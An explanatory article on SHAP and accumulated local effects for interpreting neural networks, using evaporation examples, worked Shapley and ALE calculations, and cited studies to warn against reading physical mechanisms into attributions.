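# SHAP and accumulated local effects for explaining neural networks, and the risks of reading physical mechanisms into the results

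## The model, the data and the physical process

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and accumulated local effects (ALE) are methods for describing how a trained machine-learning model responds to its inputs. SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs, and an ALE plot shows how the prediction changes, on average, as one input changes. Scientists apply both to neural networks, which do too many calculations for a person to follow. In a typical study, researchers train a network to predict evaporation or rainfall, compute SHAP values or ALE curves, find that these resemble a known physical relationship, and conclude that the network has learned the physics. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the two methods measure.

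### A network as a fitted function

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input measurement x into a prediction, given parameters determined by earlier measurements. Newton's law of gravity is a model in this sense, with one constant to fit, and so is a neural network, which has a much more flexible form and far more constants. Each of the network's inputs is a *feature*, a single variable such as air temperature or the value in one cell of a gridded map. Its output is an estimate of the *target*, such as the amount of water that evaporates from a field in a day. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are close to the measured targets in a set of examples. The parameters of the fitted function f then stay fixed, so the same temperature,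 humidity and wind speed always give the same f(x).

The weights in a neural network are much harder to interpret than the constants in Newton's laws. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show why with the school grades of Portuguese students. They fit a straight line that predicts a student's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese. Its slope is 0.77, so two students one point apart in Portuguese differ by 0.77 points in expected mathematics grade. A three-layer neural network that uses all the available student attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in it corresponds to anything about students. A large weight can raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore study how the network's outputs depend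 on its inputs instead of trying to interpret its individual weights.

Such probing produces a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model whose structure is readable from the start. *Position Paper* (2023), on machine learning and sensitivity analysis, describes a general procedure that covers both ALE and Shapley values (the basis of SHAP). The procedure takes in the trained model, a data set and some settings, queries the model with different feature values, and returns a summary of how the features influence the predictions.

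SHAP differs from an ablation experiment, in which researchers remove a feature, train a new network without it and measure how much accuracy drops. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), a study of atmospheric motions too small for weather and climate models to resolve, explains that ablation measures how well the learning problem can be solved without certain inputs, while SHAP attributes the existing network's predictions to its inputs. The two methods can easily give different results. A network retrained without humidity might do almost as well as the original, because temperature carries much of the same information, even if the original network's predictions depended heavily on humidity.

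Explanations can also be *local*, covering one prediction, or *global*, covering the whole data set. A local explanation might show why the network predicted high evaporation for a particular field on a particular day, while a global one might show how predicted evaporation generally varies with temperature. SHAP values are local, though researchers often average their absolute values over many samples to rank features globally. ALE curves are global. One reason to look at both is that a feature that ranks low globally can still determine particular predictions.

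### Correlation and interaction

Most of the trouble with explanations comes from two properties that are easy to run together. Evaporation shows both. FAO's *Chapter 3*, part of the crop-water guide of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, supplies the physics. The most vapour that air can hold, expressed as a pressure in kilopascals (kPa), depends on the temperature T in degrees Celsius:

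e°(T) = 0.6108 × exp[17.27 T / (T + 237.3)]

This gives a maximum vapour pressure of 1.705 kPa at 15°C and 3.075 kPa at 24.5°C. Relative humidity is the actual vapour pressure as a share of that maximum. The vapour pressure deficit is the difference between the two pressures, and it indicates how strongly the air can take up water.

If the air contains 1.5 kPa of water vapour all day, its relative humidity is 88% at dawn, when the temperature is 15°C, and falls to 49% by early afternoon as the air warms to 24.5°C. Temperature and relative humidity therefore move in opposite directions over the day, and each can be roughly estimated from the other. This kind of relationship is called *correlation*, and its usual measure, r, runs from −1 to 1 and captures straight-line relationships. In the weather data of *Machine learning approaches for enhanced estimation of reference evapotranspiration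 (ETo)*, the day's maximum and minimum temperatures have a correlation of 0.88. Evapotranspiration (evaporation from the soil plus the water that plants give off) has a correlation of 0.78 with maximum temperature and −0.62 with minimum relative humidity.

When variables are correlated, some combinations of their values are missing from the data set. An afternoon at 24.5°C with the dawn's 88% humidity would require a vapour pressure of about 2.7 kPa, and a dry place may never have recorded such a day. A network will still make a prediction for it, but no training example constrains that prediction.

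An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, warming air from 15 to 24.5°C raises the vapour pressure deficit by 0.14 kPa if relative humidity is held at 90%, but by 0.96 kPa, seven times as much, if it is held at 30%, so temperature has no single effect on the deficit. Wind also interacts with humidity. FAO explains that in dry air a small change in wind speed can alter evapotranspiration considerably, whereas in humid air the wind only replaces saturated air with slightly less saturated air.

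Correlation is a property of the data, while interaction is a property of the function, and either can occur without the other. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example of interaction without correlation. The features are two independent fair coins, and the target is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Either coin alone carries no information about the target, so a plot of the average response to one coin would be flat, yet the two coins together determine the target completely.

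### One plot, three questions

Suppose a network trained on weather-station records predicts evaporation, and a plot shows the prediction falling as relative humidity rises. A reader can take that plot as the answer to any of these:

- The model: how does f use humidity? If someone changes the humidity entry and feeds the network the new numbers, what happens to the output?
- The data: what does humidity tell an observer about evaporation in the measurements?
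- The process: what would happen to evaporation in the field if something made the air more humid?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that two versions of SHAP can give different attributions (shares of the prediction) to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used health-survey records of 25,535 people to fit a linear model of five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so changing it cannot change the prediction, and one version of SHAP gave it an attribution of zero. The other version gave it a share because it is correlated with features the model uses, so knowing it helps an observer guess the prediction. Chen and colleagues call the first version "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and argue that the choice should depend on the purpose.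 The first suits a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's particular model, while the second suits a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, who cares little about any one model.

A network can also rely heavily on an input that adds no information to its other inputs. For example, the FAO defines a day's mean temperature as the midpoint between its maximum and minimum, so someone who knows the maximum and minimum learns nothing from the mean. A network given all three could still compute its prediction from the mean alone, from the other two, or from some blend, with identical results on every real day.

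Patterns in the data may also differ from the physical process. Drier air draws more water out of a field, so a rise in the vapour pressure deficit should increase evapotranspiration. But plants can respond to dry air by closing their stomata, the pores in their leaves, which reduces the water they lose. *When does vapor pressure deficit drive or reduce evapotranspiration?* (Massmann, Gentine and Lin, 2018) examines which effect dominates. Evapotranspiration also affects the deficit. When the soil dries out, less water evaporates, so the air above it warms and the deficit grows. Field records reflect all these effects together, and a network fitted to them can predict well with a single curve that combines them. That curve need not match how evapotranspiration would change if someone changed only the humidity.

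*Feature salience* (2026) points out that a feature and a target can be associated because the feature causes the target, because the target causes the feature, or because something else causes both. A model can use all three kinds of association equally well for prediction, so improving its accuracy does not reveal which one is present, and neither does an attribution computed from it.

Raskutti and colleagues work out conditions under which the answers must agree for the simplest version of each question, which is whether the feature matters at all. Suppose the model reproduces the target exactly, with no noise, and the other features never determine the value of the one under study. Then, given some technical conditions, the model depends on that feature exactly when the feature adds information about the target beyond what the others supply. Likewise, if an experimenter assigns the feature's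 values at random, as in a drug trial, the feature is associated with the target exactly when it has a causal effect on it. Weather records meet neither set of conditions, because the measurements are noisy, the features overlap, and nobody assigns values such as humidity at random.

### What SHAP and ALE are computed from

Both methods need the fitted function f and a set of feature values, usually drawn from the training or test data. Standard SHAP values and ALE curves do not use the measured targets, so a researcher could get a presentable plot from a network that predicts badly. Both methods directly describe the model rather than the field, the plants or the air.

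SHAP and accumulated local effects can describe the data only through the model, and only to the extent that the model is accurate and the method evaluates it at realistic combinations of features. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a useful test, which is to ask whether the question could be answered with the best possible predictor. If it could not, it cannot be answered with a trained network either. For example, the best possible predictor of mathematics grades would show how they vary with grades in Portuguese, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese improves a student's mathematics, because the records describe students as they were and not what tutoring would have done to them. Questions of that kind require causal inference, the study of what interventions do, which needs either experiments or assumptions from outside the data.

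Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions become causal only under assumptions that are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied". SHAP's own documentation includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP with Su-In Lee in 2017. The article recommends tools like SHAP for explaining what a model is doing and for diagnosing problems, but warns against assuming that the tools also identify what to change in order to alter an outcome.

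*NASA's ECOSTRESS satellite reveals widespread midday depression in ecosystem evapotranspiration* applies SHAP to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The forest predicts shifts in the daily timing of evapotranspiration from sunlight, soil water, air temperature and vapour pressure deficit. The paper refers to "model-attributed drivers", which is accurate, but then describes the SHAP results as providing "process-relevant insight". They may do so, but vapour pressure deficit is a function of temperature and humidity, so a forest can often get similar information from either temperature or the deficit. Their relative ranking may therefore depend as much on how the forest was fitted as on how the plants behave.

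### Why scientists want explanations

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to interpret a network, one of which is to check that an accurate model is right for the right reasons. A network could predict evaporation well from the date alone, since summers are warm and dry, and then fail in a cool, wet July. An explanation showing that the date dominated every prediction would expose the problem before anyone relied on the forecasts.

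Explanations can also help with repair. FAO warns that humidity records are notoriously prone to measurement error. If the predicted evaporation rises with humidity when the physics suggests it should fall, a researcher has good reason to inspect the hygrometers. For checking and repair, the researcher mostly needs knowledge of the model, along with some idea of what a sensible model would do.

The most ambitious reason for explaining a network is to find new hypotheses, but the researcher then has no prior idea to look for. According to Wetzel and colleagues, checking whether a network has learned a concept the researcher already has in mind is usually easy, while discovering one without any initial idea is usually very difficult. Freiesleben and colleagues describe auditing a model and learning about the world from it as opposite attitudes, because an auditor is sceptical and compares the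 model with a known standard, while someone learning from the model has to trust it. They want researchers to audit the model in several rounds before trying to learn from it.

Claims that a network "has learned the physics" tend to rest on a match between its explanation and a known physical relationship. The match is then treated as a reason to trust the rest of the explanation, including parts that nobody has checked. But a match is weaker evidence when something else could have produced it. For example, a network may predict less evaporation as humidity rises, which agrees with the textbook account that moist air takes up less water. If the network has no data on sunlight, the same pattern could appear because humid days tend to be cloudy and get less sunlight.

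## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP's calculation comes from game theory, where a standard problem is how to divide a group's earnings among its members. A member's contribution usually depends on who else is taking part. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution, the Shapley value. If the members join one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the group's earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of these credits over all possible joining orders.

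*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) applies the idea to a market for gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose one player owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar by joining second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only by joining second, right after the owner of the left glove, which happens in one of the six orders. The shares are therefore 2/3 of a dollar for the owner of the left glove and 1/6 for each of the other two.

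For a game with n players, let v(S) be the amount that a group S, known as a coalition, can earn by itself. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the amount that i adds on joining S. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players ahead of i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind, out of n! orders in total. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after one particular player, and 1/3 for joining last.

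Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the players play two games and pool the earnings, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

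According to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, Shapley's own list had three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covered players who add nothing.

Only one formula fits because any game is a sum of bonuses (some of them negative), one for each coalition, which the players earn only if that whole coalition is present. Players outside the coalition add nothing to its bonus, so they get none of it. The bonus disappears if any one member leaves, so the members are interchangeable and must split it equally. By additivity, a player's total is the sum of their shares of all the bonuses. The equal split is a rule about fairness, so if seed and water produce a crop only in combination, each gets half the credit regardless of how plants grow.

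### Features as players

Applying the formula to a model requires choosing the players and the quantity to divide among them. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, long before SHAP, proposed treating the inputs of a linear regression as players and dividing up R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. Because R² measures accuracy, their method needs the measured targets, unlike standard SHAP.

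The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first applying the formula to individual predictions. Earlier methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed, which fails when features can stand in for each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the failure with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one input is 1. Hiding either input alone doesn't change the answer, because the other input still guarantees it, so both appear irrelevant. If both inputs are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer is 3/4. Revealing either input, or both, raises it to 1. The Shapley value splits that increase of 1/4 equally, giving each input 1/8.

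Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), describes the work as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. Lundberg and Lee also credit Datta, Sen and Zick, who independently arrived at a nearly identical calculation in 2016.

In SHAP, the players are the features of one data point x, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the values of the features in S are known. (Marginal and conditional SHAP define that expectation differently when features are correlated.) This expectation is the average prediction, or *baseline*, when no features are known, and f(x) when all of them are. The SHAP values divide the difference between f(x) and the baseline among the features.

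Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, produce explanations of the same form, a baseline plus one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values have this form and meet three conditions. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. The theorem takes the value function v as given, however, so two researchers who define v differently can get different Shapley values for the same prediction, even though each set is the unique solution for its v. Sarpong and Commey consider the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in attributions of this kind.

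Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP matches how people divide credit. They asked 30 people recruited online to divide a patient's sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 for a patient with only one symptom, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and participants divided the score of 2. A second group of 52 divided the winnings in a story about three men. The answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

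But a feature's SHAP value can be a poor guide to how the prediction would change if the feature changed. Relative to a patient with no symptoms, a cough adds 5 points to the score on its own but removes 3 points when there is already a fever. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP averages these effects and gives the cough +1, even though the patient's score would rise from 2 to 5 if the cough went away.

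### A worked example

Take the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and suppose that the two features are independent and each has a mean of zero. At x = (1, 2) the prediction is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The value function has four entries:

- With neither feature known, v is the average prediction. Each of the three terms averages zero, so v = 0.
- With only x₁ = 1 known, the first term is 2 and the others average zero, so v = 2.
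- With only x₂ = 2 known, the second term is 2 and the others average zero, so v = 2.
- With both known, v = 6.

There are two orders in which the features can join:

| Joining order | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2 | 4 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Each feature gets 3, and the two shares add up to the prediction of 6. The interaction term x₁x₂ equals 2, and in each order all of it is credited to the feature added second. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1 from the interaction, plus the 2 from its own term.

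The same averaging can give a SHAP value of zero to a feature that the model uses. At x = (1, −4), x₁ adds 2 if it joins first and subtracts 2 if it joins second, so its contributions average to zero. When features are independent, a feature that the model ignores also always gets zero, so a zero alone does not show whether the model uses the feature.

### The background sample

In real problems nobody knows the exact distribution of the features, so researchers supply a *background sample*, a set of rows from the data. To estimate v(S) for marginal SHAP, the software keeps the known features at their values in x, copies the others from each background row in turn, and averages the predictions. According to its documentation, the open-source SHAP library simulates missing inputs this way because most models cannot handle them. The documentation suggests using the whole training set for small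 problems and, for larger ones, either a single reference row or a summary by k-means, an algorithm that finds a few representative points. RDocumentation's page on a similar R package recommends up to 500 training rows.

The choice of background sample can change the attributions. In the worked example, suppose that x₂ averages 2 in the background sample instead of 0. The baseline rises from 0 to 2, x₁ gets 4, and x₂ gets 0, although the model, the data point and the prediction of 6 are unchanged.

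Both sets of attributions are correct, but they are measured against different baselines. If the background sample covers a whole year, SHAP explains why predicted evaporation on a July day is higher than the average prediction for the year, and temperature will probably get a large share of the difference. If the sample contains only July days, SHAP explains how the same prediction differs from the July average, and temperature may get almost no share.

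A single reference row can be even more arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model with height, weight and gender as features and a reference row of zeros. Swapping which gender is coded 0 changes that feature's attribution for the same person from 0 to −10, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Physical units cause a similar problem, since a temperature of zero means freezing point in degrees Celsius but absolute zero in kelvins. In their survey of 24 algorithms, Chen and colleagues recommend that every study report its type of SHAP, its background distribution and its estimation method.

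### Estimating the values for a neural network

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so n features form 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, thirty give more than a billion, and a small weather map with a hundred grid cells gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Marginal SHAP also runs the network once per background row for each coalition. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default only for models with up to eight features. For models with many more features, researchers usually have to estimate the values.

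KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model because it needs only the predictions. It draws a sample of coalitions, estimates v for each, and writes each coalition as a row of ones (known features) and zeros (absent features). It then fits a linear regression that predicts v from those ones and zeros. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. In the regression, a coalition of s features out of n has the weight

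(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has seventy times the weight of a coalition of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the regression to match the baseline and the prediction exactly.

In the worked example, the only other coalitions are x₁ alone and x₂ alone, both with v = 2. The coefficients must add up to 6, so the best fit is 3 and 3. The regression overestimates both single-feature coalitions by 1 because a model that only adds up separate effects cannot represent the interaction. Its coefficients still equal the Shapley values exactly. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that this holds for any game if the regression includes every coalition. With only a sample of coalitions, the estimates vary from run to run.

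One way to reduce that variation is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove why this helps. Any value function is the sum of two parts, one that changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement and one that stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the part that changes sign, and pairing stops the other part from interfering with the regression. Fumagalli and colleagues used this result to design an estimator, OddSHAP, and tested it on a crime data set with 101 features, using about 11,000 evaluations of the value function. The mean squared error was 2.7 for an estimator that samples joining orders, 0.75 for an improved version of KernelSHAP, and 0.13 for OddSHAP. The largest error was about twenty times the smallest, so an unconverged estimate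 can be a real source of error in a study with many features.

KernelSHAP may need thousands of network runs to explain one prediction. DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of Deep SHAP, is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity for the input x with its activity for a reference input, then passes credit for the differences backwards from the output to the features. The Shapley values of a single component, such as a weighted sum or a maximum, are easy to calculate. DeepExplainer calculates them for each component, chains them together through the network, and averages the results over the background rows. An example in SHAP's README uses 100 background images to explain a network that recognises handwritten digits.

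Chaining the components gives only approximate SHAP values. For example, suppose a network has a single neuron that outputs x₁ − x₂ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the output is 2. With the other input held at 0, x₁ = 3 would produce 3 and x₂ = 1 would produce 0, so the exact SHAP values are 2.5 and −0.5. Because x₁ − x₂ is positive here, the neuron outputs the difference unchanged, so DeepExplainer treats it as linear and gives 3 and −1. The SHAP documentation notes that DeepExplainer's values sum to the prediction minus the baseline, but both pairs sum to 2, so a correct sum does not show that the individual values are correct. Chen and colleagues classify Deep SHAP as biased, which means that its error does not average out.

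Gradient-based versions such as GradientSHAP move the input gradually from a background row to x and add up the network's sensitivity to each feature along the way. On a straight path from (0, 0), this gives 3 and 3 for the worked example, the same as exact SHAP. For the single-neuron network it gives 3 and −1, which matches DeepExplainer but differs from exact SHAP because all the features change together instead of joining one at a time. Chen and colleagues relate this kind of calculation to Aumann–Shapley values, which extend Shapley's idea to games with infinitely many players. The "SHAP values" reported for a neural network in two papers may therefore be slightly different quantities.

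### Reading the plots

A *waterfall plot* explains one prediction. It starts at the baseline, adds a bar for each feature's SHAP value, and ends at the prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), for example, describes a random forest that predicted a loan default with a score of 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53. The unpaid balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 difference.

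A waterfall plot does not show interactions. Under the same assumptions, the model g = 3x₁ + 1.5x₂, which has no interactions, would give the same plot at (1, 2) as 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with two bars of length 3. The bars also do not show how sensitive the prediction is to each feature. In the worked example, the bars are equal, but raising x₁ by 1 would increase the prediction by 4, while raising x₂ by 1 would increase it by 2.

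Researchers usually show each feature's average absolute SHAP value as a bar chart. This global score leaves out the direction of each effect and how often it occurs. A feature that changes predicted evaporation by 4 mm on one day in a hundred scores 0.04 mm, the same as one that changes it by 0.04 mm every day. The first feature could still matter more for predicting a drought. The ranking of features can also change when researchers retrain the network.

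A *summary plot* keeps the individual values. Each feature has its own row, with one dot per data point. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. If the dots for high humidity lie to the left of zero, high humidity lowered the predictions for those days. The rare 4 mm effect would appear as a few dots far from the rest. However, a reader cannot tell which dots in different rows belong to the same day, and colour is too imprecise to distinguish a steady decline from a sudden threshold.

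A *dependence plot* has one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Of the SHAP displays, it most resembles a physical response curve. In marginal SHAP, all the dots lie on a single curve if the model has no interactions, so vertical scatter is a sign of interaction. In the worked example, the SHAP value of x₁ is 2x₁ + x₁x₂/2. At x₁ = 1 it ranges from 1 to 3 as x₂ goes from −2 to 2, and colouring the dots by x₂ would make this pattern visible.

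Even then, the dots do not show how the prediction changes with x₁, because half of the interaction is in the plot for x₂. Among data points with x₂ = −2, the SHAP value of x₁ rises by 1 for every unit increase in x₁, but the prediction is 2x₁ − 2 − 2x₁, which is always −2.

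## How ALE traces the response to one feature

Unlike a SHAP dependence plot, a *partial dependence (PD) plot* shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) proposed ALE plots as an alternative because PD plots can be badly wrong when features are correlated.

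### Partial dependence and marginal plots

To draw a PD curve for temperature, a researcher sets the temperature to one value in every row of the data, leaves the other features alone, and averages the network's predictions. Repeating this for a range of temperatures gives the curve. With two features, its height at x₁ is

PD(x₁) = E[ f(x₁, X₂) ]

where E means the average and X₂ takes its values from the whole data set, whatever x₁ is. At 24.5°C, the average therefore includes rows from dawn with a relative humidity of 88%, so the network may have to make predictions for combinations of features unlike any in its training data, which is called *extrapolation*.

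Apley and Zhu give an example of the error this can cause. They fitted a regression tree with 100 end nodes to 200 data points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, with x₁ + x₂² as the target. The PD curve was much too high near x₁ = 0.2 because it averaged in the tree's predictions for points with a small x₁ and a large x₂. There were no data in that region, and the tree's predictions there were far too large.

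A *marginal plot*, or M plot, avoids extrapolation by averaging only the rows in which x₁ is already close to the value of interest:

M(x₁) = E[ f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁ ]

But hot days also tend to be drier and sunnier than cool days, so an M plot for temperature includes the effects of humidity and sunshine too. In Apley and Zhu's example, the M plots for x₁ and x₂ were nearly the same curve, although one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola. An M plot can even show an effect for a feature that the model doesn't use (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*).

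### The ALE calculation

ALE also looks only at nearby rows, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a smooth model, the definition is

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z ] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the lowest value of x₁ up to the value of interest. The derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the local effect, the rate at which the prediction changes as x₁ changes and x₂ stays put. The formula averages this rate over the rows found at each value z and then adds up the averages. With a finite data set, the steps are:

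1. Cut the range of the feature into K intervals, with edges z₀, z₁, … z_K.
2. Make two copies of each data point. In one, move the feature to the left edge of the interval that contains the point, and in the other, move it to the right edge. Leave all other features unchanged.
3. Run the model on both copies and subtract the left prediction from the right one.
4. Average these differences within each interval.
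5. Starting from zero at z₀, add up the averages from left to right.
6. Shift the whole curve vertically so that its average over the data is zero.

The subtraction in the third step removes the effects of correlated features. Both copies of a point have the same x₂, so if the model is x₁ + x₂², the x₂² terms cancel and only the width of the interval remains.

In an example with f = x₁ + x₂, the two data points are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and the interval edges for x₁ are 0, 1 and 2. Moving the first point's x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1.5. Moving the second point's x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the prediction from 2.5 to 3.5. Each interval therefore contributes 1, and the ALE curve rises from 0 to 1 to 2. For data along the line x₂ = x₁, the M plot shows 2x₁ because x₂ rises with x₁, and the PD plot shows x₁ + 1 because x₂ averages 1.

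| x₁ | ALE before centring | M plot | PD plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The true effect of x₁ has a slope of 1. ALE and PD both recover this slope, while the M plot doubles it. Centring the ALE curve with Apley and Zhu's formula subtracts 1.5 from each value, which gives −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and leaves the slope unchanged.

PD gets the slope right here only because f follows the same formula everywhere. PD evaluates f at (0, 1.5) and (2, 0.5), which are far from the data, whereas ALE moves each data point by only 0.5. Suppose a trained network matches f everywhere except near (0, 1.5), where it predicts 3.5 instead of 1.5. The PD curve would then start at 2 instead of 1 and appear flat between 0 and 1. The ALE curve would not change, because ALE never evaluates the network there.

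### Evidence that the difference matters

Apley and Zhu tested ALE and PD on neural networks with ten hidden neurons, trained on 50 noisy data sets with the same target, x₁ + x₂². In cross-validation (tests on data held out from training), the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, close to the theoretical optimum of 97.2%. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola for every data set, but the PD curves varied so widely that many were useless. The networks' high accuracy did not prevent this, because cross-validation tested them only where there were data, and the PD curves also depended on predictions elsewhere.

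With real data, nobody knows the true curve. Apley and Zhu trained a network on 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with features such as the hour, the month, the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which accounts for humidity and wind. The ALE curve for feeling temperature rose until about 26°C and then fell. The PD curve for the same network kept rising, even above 40°C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, since a plausible curve can still be wrong. But the example shows that two standard plots of the same network can support opposite conclusions about rentals on hot days.

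An ALE curve joins together local changes in the network's predictions, each calculated from data near that value of the feature. In a curve for temperature, the part near 5°C comes from cold days, with the humidity and sunlight of cold days, and the part near 30°C comes from hot ones. The curve does not show what the network would predict for a January day warmed to 30°C. Even for a model without interactions, Apley and Zhu warn against reading the curve as the result of sweeping one feature across its range while holding the rest fixed, because such a sweep would leave the region of the data.

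Accumulating the local effects is well justified when the model is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of each feature. ALE then recovers each function exactly, apart from a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. Partial dependence (PD) also does this if the model is additive everywhere, not just near the data.

### Intervals, sparse data and cost

An analyst has to choose the number of intervals. Wide intervals blur the shape of the curve and bring back some extrapolation, because their edges may be far from the data points. Narrow intervals contain few points, so their averages are noisy. Since the curve is a running total, an error in one interval shifts everything to its right.

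Apley and Zhu, who used 100 intervals for the bike data, place the edges at quantiles so that every interval contains about the same number of data points. This prevents empty intervals, but intervals become wide where data are scarce. If a weather station has recorded only a few days above 32°C, the last interval might run from 32 to 41°C. ALE would then evaluate the network at 41°C with the humidity of a 33°C day, making the end of the curve unreliable. For categories without a natural order, such as soil types, the analyst must choose an order before taking differences between neighbours.

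*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which no single interval width works. The true curve rises and falls over half of the feature's range and is flat over the other half, and there are only 60 data points. Five equal intervals missed the shape of the curved half, while fifty left about one point per interval and gave a very noisy estimate. The paper's method, RHALE (Robust and Heterogeneity-aware ALE), automatically varies the width of the intervals to keep the variation in local effects within each one small. It uses wider intervals when narrower ones are only about as good, and typically requires each to contain at least a twentieth of the data. In the example, it used six intervals for the curved half and one for the flat half.

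RHALE also replaces the predictions at each interval's two edges with the model's derivative at each data point. These derivatives take little computation for a neural network. A wide interval does not cause extrapolation, because no data point has to move to the edges.

Standard ALE needs two predictions per data point, regardless of the number of intervals, while a PD curve needs one prediction per data point for every position on the curve. With 17,393 rows and 100 positions, ALE needs 34,786 predictions and PD needs about 1.7 million. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, each ALE curve for the bike data took less than a second and each PD curve took about five seconds.

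### What the average hides

Averaging can cancel a strong effect. Molnar and colleagues simulated data from

y = 3x₁ − 6x₂ + 12x₂ × [1 if x₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

with three independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. When x₃ is negative, y falls by 6 for each unit of x₂. When x₃ is positive, y rises by 6. They trained a random forest on 1,000 such observations, and its PD curve for x₂ was almost flat, although x₂ has a stronger effect than x₁ on every single observation. They warn that ALE plots can mislead in the same way. About half the points in any interval of x₂ contribute a slope of −6 and the other half a slope of +6, so an ideal ALE curve is flat too. An importance score based only on the height of the curve would be close to zero.

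One remedy is to plot a separate *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve for each data point. The PD curve is the average of these curves. In the simulation, the ICE curves for x₂ split into a rising group and a falling group. But each ICE curve varies the feature across its full range, so when features are correlated, it extrapolates just as PD does.

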